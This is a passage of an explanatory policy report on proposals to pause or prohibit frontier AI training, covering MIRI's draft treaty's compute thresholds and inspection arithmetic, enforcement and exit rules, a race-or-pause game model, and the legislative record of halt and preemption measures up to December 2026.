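| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with monitoring and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same thresholds. The approval rule would give two governments power over everyone else's research. For example, a French university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations would have to open its code and data to inspection, and a Chinese official could refuse permission. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 operations.

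The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which resembles the second part of the American bill's definition. It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to count operations, not prove that a system met the definition.

Under a separate rule in the draft, any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, so the public would not lose today's chatbots.

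The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Governments could not fund, publish or teach research that the technical body prohibited. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting only computing power would let AI keep improving through better algorithms.

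### What sixteen chips can train

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If a training run uses half of that capacity, 16 chips perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second

They would reach 10^22 in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 in a hundred times as long, or about four years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on these chips. On either assumption, a small hidden cluster could complete a run that its owner should have reported, but it would need years to break the main prohibition.

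The limit on improving existing models is easier to break. Sixteen chips could perform 10^23 operations in about five months, or ten weeks in 8-bit arithmetic. Developers have published the weights of many capable models, so a secret team could download one and spend those months making it better at hacking. Scher and colleagues suggest the technical body might have to lower the chip limit to eight, which would double these times.

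A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips could also work together, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if the connections between them did not slow the work. The draft treats chips that share a task as a single cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but someone would still have to discover it. For that reason, the draft restricts research that would make distributed training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 such clusters.

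A declared data centre, by contrast, is easy to find but very fast. With 100,000 H100s, a company could reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. An inspector who visited once a month would almost certainly miss a run that short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

### How inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, because these sites draw a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and whistleblowers. The team expects authorities to register clusters of 100 chips by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year, well after the draft's 120-day deadline. A country could therefore miss the deadline despite an honest effort, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was hiding chips.

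Inspectors at a declared site would need to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Chips with secure built-in monitoring might eventually replace most inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take two to five years to develop.

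*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a less intrusive way to verify a slowdown. Each company would log how it used its chips and publish the share that went to improving AI capabilities. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts that share from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. The paper argues that basic record-keeping would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

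An error of that size might be acceptable for a slowdown but not for MIRI's prohibition. If a company with 500,000 H100s hid 6 per cent of its computing power, it would have 30,000 chips to use in secret. At half capacity, these could perform 10^24 operations in less than a day and 10^26 in about eleven weeks.

Research is harder to monitor than chips because it may need little equipment. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track a group that size.

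That estimate was more reassuring in 2025 than it is now, because AI agents have taken over part of the work. The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, on the assumption that these cannot do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would also have to control how people use models, which would require much more invasive inspection. Inspectors might have to read what agents were working on as well as confirm that no training was under way.

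Such monitoring would worry anyone concerned about privacy or free speech. There is some precedent in American law, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but argue that the present course is worse because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly close.

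### Enforcement between two superpowers

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the suspected country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and it would face no more than 20 such visits a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites, and each would have to rely mainly on its own spies to monitor the other. Excluding the suspected country from the vote would fix this.

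Punishment would start with trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The member would need credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, but would not need the council's permission. The council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression.

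That promise is hard to believe between nuclear powers. A government that had complied, or believed it had, would regard a missile strike on its data centre as an attack. Scher and colleagues cite precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, in which the target was much weaker than its attackers. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, which may be true for smaller countries. The United States and China would probably comply only as long as each thought the agreement served its interests.

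A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate, and North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the prospect of sanctions.

Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence of steps toward the full agreement, since they do not expect governments to adopt all of it at once. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, which could include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would test verification methods and negotiate limits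 before the full agreement took effect. Arms control has often developed in this way, but AI would continue to advance during the early stages, when nothing would limit training.

### How long the threshold would last

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, which would steadily weaken a fixed limit on operations. Their limit of 10^24 operations was slightly below the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for its V3 model, which they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. Sixteen months later, at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what had taken about 4.3 × 10^24. The limit would now allow a model somewhat better than V3, which it was meant to rule out, provided that inspectors approved the newer training methods.

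Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations gives a better idea of the remaining margin. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, at 10^24, so a model could use fewer than 10^26 operations and still be blocked. Anthropic has said that some of these models used much less than 10^26, but not how much less.

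Suppose a 2026 model did take 10^26 operations, and training continued to get three times more efficient each year. Its successors would need ever less hardware to reach the same ability:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s at half capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 400 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 44 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 6 to 7 months |
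| 8 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |

The computation needed to train the model would fall below MIRI's limit after a little over four years, or after about two years and nine months if it had started at only 2 × 10^25 operations. After eight years, someone could secretly train an equivalent model on a cluster that inspectors were not required to visit.

The technical body could lower the limit, but a tenfold cut would add only about two years at this rate. Slowing algorithmic progress would help much more. If the research restrictions reduced the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to a hypothetical 1.3, the compute needed to train a 10^26 model would take more than 17 years to fall below the limit. The research restrictions are the most objectionable part of MIRI's draft, but a long halt would depend on them more than on the exact threshold.

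Some other plans would let research continue and make the results public, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit those results. One reply to backslashN concluded that such a pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped, because a covert project would need less hardware than they assumed.

National laws have a smaller margin because their thresholds are higher. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. These criteria would help a national regulator, but rival governments would find them harder to agree on, because they can dispute the result of a capability test more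 easily than a count of operations.

### How the other proposals differ

Like MIRI's proposal, an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has two tiers. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" and a lower "Danger Threshold", above which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, also relies on coordination between countries and aims to solve the problem for at least 20 years. It would prohibit some routes to superintelligence, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed.

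PauseAI wants a treaty to pause training of the most powerful general AI systems, with an international agency to oversee it. Under the conditional AI safety treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory supports, developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development only if it found the risk unacceptable. In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, asking governments to decide jointly, by the end of 2026, what AI must never do.

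| Proposal | What it would forbid | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters, research towards superintelligence | No set date; the US and China would both have to agree to relax it |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and some routes to it | Meant to last at least 20 years |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training the most powerful general AI | When developers can build it safely and under democratic control |
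| Conditional AI safety treaty | Development that auditors find too dangerous | When the risk becomes acceptable |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Uses or behaviours that governments choose | No end date |

A government that doubts AI is dangerous yet would find the conditional treaty the easiest to sign, since its companies could keep developing AI until they failed an audit. But the treaty has the same weaknesses as a national conditional pause, plus a diplomatic one, because an American institute might hesitate to halt an American company on evidence that the institute's Chinese counterpart disputed. A treaty on red lines might not slow development at all. Governments could agree that AI must never launch nuclear weapons, for instance, and continue to train ever larger models.

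Other researchers want to slow development rather than halt it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. That would leave more time to solve problems as they appeared, but governments would have to keep deciding what pace was safe.

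### Ending an agreement without a race

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. The commentary suggests that restrictions might end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and had reached a consensus on methods that work. Until then, either superpower could block any relaxation of the limits.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified what had to be true for the whole treaty to end. They mostly explain how one country can leave. Finke judges possible ending conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to each country, and whether they have worked before.

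No condition for ending the halt does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to restart at full speed. Requiring progress in safety research would tie the end of the halt much more closely to the danger, but governments may disagree about how much progress is enough. They could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, though somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could deliberately cause an accident.

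Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time, so a longer notice period might let a country outside the agreement catch up before a member was free to respond.

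This arrangement would probably attract more signatories than MIRI's, since a government that changed its mind could leave within months. It would also be fragile, because a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then oppose an extension. The paper does not specify what happens if members cannot agree on an extension. Negotiators could prevent one country from ending the agreement this way by making the extension automatic unless most members voted against it.

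### When a halt serves a country's own interest

Many critics assume that such an agreement would fail because each country would gain by cheating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this assumption with a game between two countries, each of which chooses to race or to pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The result depends on these quantities:

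- Δ, the leading country's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are level
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- C, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, where the value of winning safely is 1
- σ, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take
- s, the chance that the winner's system is safe, which is 0.85 for a country that raced and 1 for one that paused

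Racing gives a country a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. The model calculates it as B = (1 − s)/σ. If P is a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, the country does better to pause only when:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Suppose two countries are evenly matched, so that P is 0.5, and let W be 1 and σ be 0.1. B is then 1.5, and the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. If the countries think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.59 times the value of winning, both will race. If they think it would be more than 8.86 times that value, each will pause regardless of what the other does. In between, they will pause only if they trust each other to do the same.

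With C set at 5, for example, each country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Country races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Neither country gains by cheating on a pause, since racing would cut its payoff from 0.50 to 0.08. But if a country expects the other to race, racing is slightly less bad than pausing. A treaty with good verification would be most valuable in this situation, because the countries already want to cooperate and only lack trust in each other.

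The model's weakest assumption is its definition of a pause. In the model, a country that pauses can still win the race, and whatever it builds is certain to be safe, so when both countries pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. This resembles slow, perfectly careful development more than a moratorium, under which nobody would build superintelligence at all. A real moratorium would delay the benefits of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, without guaranteeing that the system eventually built would be safe. Pausing is therefore less attractive than it is in the model.

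Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The game has only two players and a single round, and it treats each country as one rational actor, although presidents face elections and companies lobby. They also assume that both sides know how harmful losing control would be, when in practice governments act on what they believe. They argue that concern is rising, but their examples of government action, such as the first AI safety summits and institutes, date from 2023 and 2024. The model refutes the claim that racing is always rational, but it can't establish whether the US or Chinese government thinks losing control would be harmful enough to justify stopping.

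### Whether one country should stop first

The usual objection to one country stopping alone is that a rival would take the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The critic noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced plans to develop superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, agree that if America paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months.

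Stopping first could also weaken a country's bargaining position. China might see little reason to accept inspectors in return for a pause that the United States had already begun. If the American public then saw Chinese models pull ahead, Congress would probably end the pause, and companies might abandon safety work while rushing to catch up.

On the other hand, a country in the lead has less to lose by waiting. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries raced, with W and σ as before. The leader should then pause, even while its rival races, if the harm from losing control would exceed about 1.4 times the value of winning. But the follower would keep racing unless it put that harm above about 3.6 times the value of winning, and the leader's pause would raise the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.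 A cautious leader could therefore pause rationally and still make a less careful country more likely to win.

Supporters can reply that Chinese developers learn from American research and products, so their progress might slow once there was less to copy. A country that had already stopped could also propose a treaty without anyone suspecting that it wanted to slow its rivals while continuing in secret. And if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters believe, being the first to build it would not protect a country, because the country could not control it.

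These arguments favour a short American pause over an open-ended one. The United States could stop for three months, invite inspectors to confirm it, and offer to extend the pause if China stopped too. If China refused, the United States would probably still have a lead. Congress could also pass a halt that took effect only when China adopted a comparable one. This would avoid the risk of stopping alone but would not show much goodwill. An indefinite American ban is much harder to defend on these grounds, because the United States would lose its lead in less than a year.

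Britain's choice is different because it has a much smaller share of frontier development. A British ban would give up less of a lead, but it would also delay superintelligence less. Its main effect abroad would be as an example of a working law that British negotiators could show other governments.

### Where governments stand

In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the United States was winning the AI race. That makes him unlikely to propose halting AI development, though a leader who feels secure may find it easier to negotiate than one who is behind.

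Chinese officials have spoken more readily about international rules. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to pause AI at critical moments, and in 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither committed China to limit training. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat this agreement as a foundation for further talks, but it is far easier to accept than a ban on frontier training.

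Company leaders have been more open than the White House to slowing AI development. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Britain has proposed the Manchester Compact instead of a moratorium. The compact resembles the joint declaration at the start of MIRI's sequence. Britain's G20 presidency would give Burnham a chance to propose it to the United States and China. But a country could endorse the compact's principle of human control and still train larger models, since nearly every developer already claims to keep its systems under human control.

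Governments have already negotiated a binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. The United States and Britain signed it. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit training. In July 2026, Finke described efforts towards an agreement that would limit AI development as still "in very early stages". Governments show no sign of meeting the Global Call's end-of-year deadline.

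## Which proposals reached a legislature or a vote

No legislature appears to have voted on banning superintelligence or pausing the training of frontier models. Legislatures have voted on narrower measures, such as whether a company may release a dangerous model or build a large data centre, and most of these votes were in American state legislatures. In July 2025 the US Senate voted on what the press called an AI moratorium, but that measure would have stopped states from regulating AI and left companies free to develop it.

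### The record up to December 2026

Eighteen proposals had got this far by December 2026, with the least advanced first:

| Proposal | Year | Type of halt | Furthest stage | Recorded vote on substance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | 2023 | Pause on training | Open letter | None | Six months passed without a pause |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | 2025 | Prohibition | Public statement | None | No law resulted |
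| MIRI's draft treaty | 2025 | Prohibition by treaty | Published draft | None | No known negotiations |
| Amodei's proposed law | 2026 | Conditional pause and timed wait | Published principles | None | No bill |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 2026 | Prohibition, plus a pause | Text published; reportedly introduced | None | No known bill number |
| US AI Risk Evaluation Act | 2025 | No release without testing | Introduced | None | Lapses on 3 January 2027 |
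| US AI Kill Switch Act | 2026 | Conditional shutdown | Introduced | None | Lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | 2026 | Conditional pause | Sent to committee | None | Lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| US AI Data Center Moratorium Act | 2026 | Moratorium on construction | Sent to committee in both chambers | None | Lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| UK amendment NC12 | 2026 | Conditional shutdown | Tabled | None | No sign of adoption |
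| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | 2026 | Prohibition | Introduced | None | No second reading; government opposed |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | 2022 | Conditional order to stop use or supply | Committee | Passed second reading in April 2023 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Maine L.D. 307 | 2026 | 18-month moratorium on construction | Passed both chambers | 79–62 and 21–13; override failed, 72–65 | Vetoed |
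| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Prohibition on risky releases | Passed both chambers | Senate 32–1; final votes about three to one | Vetoed |
| New York Responsible Data Center Development Act | 2026 | One-year moratorium on permits | Passed both chambers | 102–39 and probably 43–17 | No known decision by the governor |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Prohibition on risky releases | Signed | 58–1 and 119–22 | In amended form, without the prohibition |
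| New York Executive Order 62 | 2026 | Moratorium on permits | In force | None needed | In force |
| EU AI Act, power to withdraw models | 2024 | Conditional halt to sales | In force | 523–46 | In force |

The first four proposals in the table have not become bills. It is less clear whether Sanders and Casar have formally introduced the American superintelligence ban. Some journalists reported in September that they had, while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote only that they were "unveiling" it. No bill number has been found.

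Six proposals, including Sobel's bill, certainly reached a legislature but never got a vote on their contents. Four of these are in Congress, where most AI bills also stop before such a vote. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's selective list of federal AI legislation contained one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on sexual images published without consent. Bills on sexual deepfakes and on children's online safety had each passed one chamber. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections.

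Six measures got a vote on their contents, and none would have ordered a company to stop training. The Maine bill and New York's data centre bill restricted construction, while the other four dealt with the release, sale or use of AI.

New York's legislature voted on both of these approaches, a year apart, so the results can be fairly compared. The RAISE Act won 84 per cent of the votes cast in the Assembly and 98 per cent in the Senate, while the data centre pause won about 72 per cent in each. But the RAISE Act also contained disclosure rules, which many members may have cared about more than its prohibition on risky releases. Both houses later voted to amend the act, which removed the prohibition.

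### Debates and permissions in the UK

The UK Parliament has probably discussed superintelligence more than any other national legislature, but it has not voted on whether to ban it. Several of the debates could not have ended in a vote. On 8 January 2026, for example, peers met in Grand Committee, where they cannot hold formal votes. Parallel Parliament's record of that debate includes a call for ministers to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked a question about a moratorium, but there was no motion for the House to vote on.

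Ben Lake's debate on 19 November was more prominent. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the Backbench Business Committee had approved a debate on advanced AI for Westminster Hall. Davies places Lake's debate in the main chamber, so either the venue changed or these were separate debates. MPs can vote on a backbench motion in the chamber, but there is no sign of a vote in this case.

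Sobel's bill did require a decision by the Commons. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* lists "Leave for Bill: Artificial Superintelligence" among the decisions of 8 September. Leave is only permission to introduce a bill, not Commons support for a ban. The next day's decisions include a similar item for a bill on personal data and digital twins, which suggests that these requests are routine.

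A cross-party group of MPs tabled the shutdown amendment, NC12, on 18 March 2026, according to the same forum post, but it got no further. Tabling an amendment does not oblige the House to vote on it. The amendment shows that ControlAI, which the post says started with no contacts in Parliament, had found MPs willing to put their names to specific legal powers.

### Other legislatures

Out-Law reports that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. There is no sign yet of a resulting bill outside Britain and the United States.

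No American state legislator appears to have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence or pause training. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, so one may have gone unnoticed. The prohibitions in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act came closest to doing so.

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law responded to the 2023 pause letter with their own letter. They shared some of its concerns but asked for a global summit instead of a pause. There is no sign that the Parliament has since voted on a resolution or amendment calling for a moratorium on frontier training or a ban on superintelligence.

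The AI Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 contains a power that resembles a conditional pause on sales. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has some force because a company that left the European market to avoid it would still lose its European customers.

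It would do much less to slow development. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. If the Commission took a model off sale in Europe, its developer could still use it in California to build the next one. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it does not ban superintelligence.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would similarly have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using or supplying it, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. The Commons passed the bill at second reading as part of a larger package that included privacy law, but it was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. There is no sign of a Canadian bill to pause training or ban superintelligence.

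In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose a pause. There is no known Australian bill for one.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In American news coverage from 2025, "the AI moratorium" usually means a proposed halt to state regulation of AI. House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing most laws that specifically restricted AI models or systems for ten years, and the bill would not have replaced those laws with federal safety rules.

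The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, without a separate vote on the bar on state regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, later admitted she had not known the bar was in it and said it would have been a reason to vote no. Her vote against it would have defeated the package. The House vote is therefore poor evidence of how many representatives wanted to stop state regulation.

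Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids a filibuster but allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the bar on state AI laws as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed to shorten the bar to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and proposed removing the bar.

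The Senate removed the bar on state AI laws on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against removal. But Cruz also voted to remove the bar, after losing the support needed to keep it, so the result greatly exaggerates how united senators were. It is also weak evidence of their views on halting AI, because a senator could want to protect state laws on deepfakes and child safety while opposing any limit on training.

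### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption later that year, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December. In an executive order, Trump then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so he also asked advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or, for the most part, on data centre infrastructure.

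The next major attempt was a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) explains that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

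House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is one of them. The FRONTIER Act kept a narrower form of preemption.

Senators were working on a different compromise in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, but would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither chamber appears to have voted on this draft or the Obernolte–Trahan one, and Congress does not appear to have passed any general law preempting state AI laws.

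### What preemption would do to a state pause

Suppose California passed a two-year pause on training runs above 10^26 operations, starting in January 2027 and enforced with civil fines. If Congress had enacted the House's ten-year bar in July 2025, California could not have enforced the pause until July 2035. If Congress instead enacted a three-year bar on state development laws in January 2027, the bar would last until January 2030. The pause would have expired in January 2029 without stopping any training runs.

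Three years is also a long time in this field. Three years before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model.

Whether California's pause could survive either bar would depend on the bar's wording. The House's version of the ten-year bar exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, so California might have saved its pause by punishing violations with prison instead of fines. The bar was meant to protect companies from state regulation, but this exemption would have encouraged states to write harsher penalties. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is aimed at disclosure and audit rules and does not clearly cover a pause on training, so California could argue that its law was still valid.

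A state ban on releasing dangerous models would be a harder case under a bar on state laws that regulate AI development. The state could argue that it regulated only the sale of a finished product. A company could reply that the ban also regulates development, because the company had to design and train the model differently to meet the state's standard. Drafters could settle this by stating whether "development" includes release.

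Data centre halts would be much more likely to survive preemption. New York's order works through environmental permits, which states have long controlled. A halt that covered only sites used for training AI would be easier to challenge. Preemption could therefore leave states free to stop construction over electricity bills but not to stop the AI training that supporters of a pause worry about.

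Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules, and that a single state should not decide national policy. The second point has some merit, since a pause in California would restrain several of the world's leading developers, and voters elsewhere would have no say in it. But state legislatures are the only ones in the United States that have passed any of these halts, and preemption would prevent them from passing more.

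That trade could be good or bad for campaigners, depending on what Congress offers in return. The 2025 bar came with no federal safety rules. The September draft includes a power to block unsafe models that would apply to developers in every state, whereas both state prohibitions on risky releases failed before they could take effect. A campaigner could reasonably give up the chance of another state law for that power if Congress passed it together with the limit on state laws.

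## Why the proposals stalled

Most bills fail, and most of these proposals were less than a year old in December 2026. Beyond that, the best-supported explanation is opposition from presidents, governors and ministers. American state legislatures passed four bills imposing halts. Governors vetoed two and weakened a third, and New York's governor has so far responded to the fourth by issuing a narrower order. In Congress and the House of Commons, leaders who shared the executive's view controlled what came to a vote. Campaign money, shallow public demand and disagreements among supporters probably contributed too, but their effects are harder to isolate.

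### Control of the agenda

In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them, about one in 60, became law. Leaders often fold the text of one bill into another, so the share of bills whose text becomes law is a little higher. The volume is similar in the present Congress, where members had introduced nearly 15,000 bills by the end of July 2026, judging by the numbers assigned to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061).

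Even a popular bill can take many months to become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took eleven months after Senator Ted Cruz first introduced it in June 2024, even though the first lady campaigned for it and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. By early December, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had been before Congress for little more than four months, and members had spent much of that time campaigning for re-election.

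Republicans control both chambers until January 2027, so they chair every committee. Sanders's bill to pause data centre construction went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Cruz had spent part of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, so he was very unlikely to schedule a markup for the bill.

Leaders' control of the agenda explains why the House version of the data centre moratorium never got a vote, but the bill would almost certainly have lost one. It had 15 sponsors. If 218 House members sign a discharge petition, they can force a vote on a bill that a committee has ignored. Members did this in November 2025 to get a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, which House leaders had resisted.

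The same is true in Britain, where five ten-minute-rule bills became law in 14 years. The Commons can hear two such motions in most sitting weeks, so MPs probably introduced several hundred of these bills in that time, and fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. Sobel's bill also lacked the support to get through a Friday debate. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI, report that the campaign had 125 supporters in Westminster and the devolved legislatures in May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 MPs had signed up, fewer than half of the 100 needed to force a decision.

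### Governors, ministers and the president

State governors provide the clearest evidence, because they acted after legislatures had voted. Newsom, Mills and Hochul are all Democrats, and each accepted part of the case for regulation, so party hostility does not explain their decisions. A governor answers for lost jobs and investment across a whole state, and may therefore see more harm in a halt than a legislator does.

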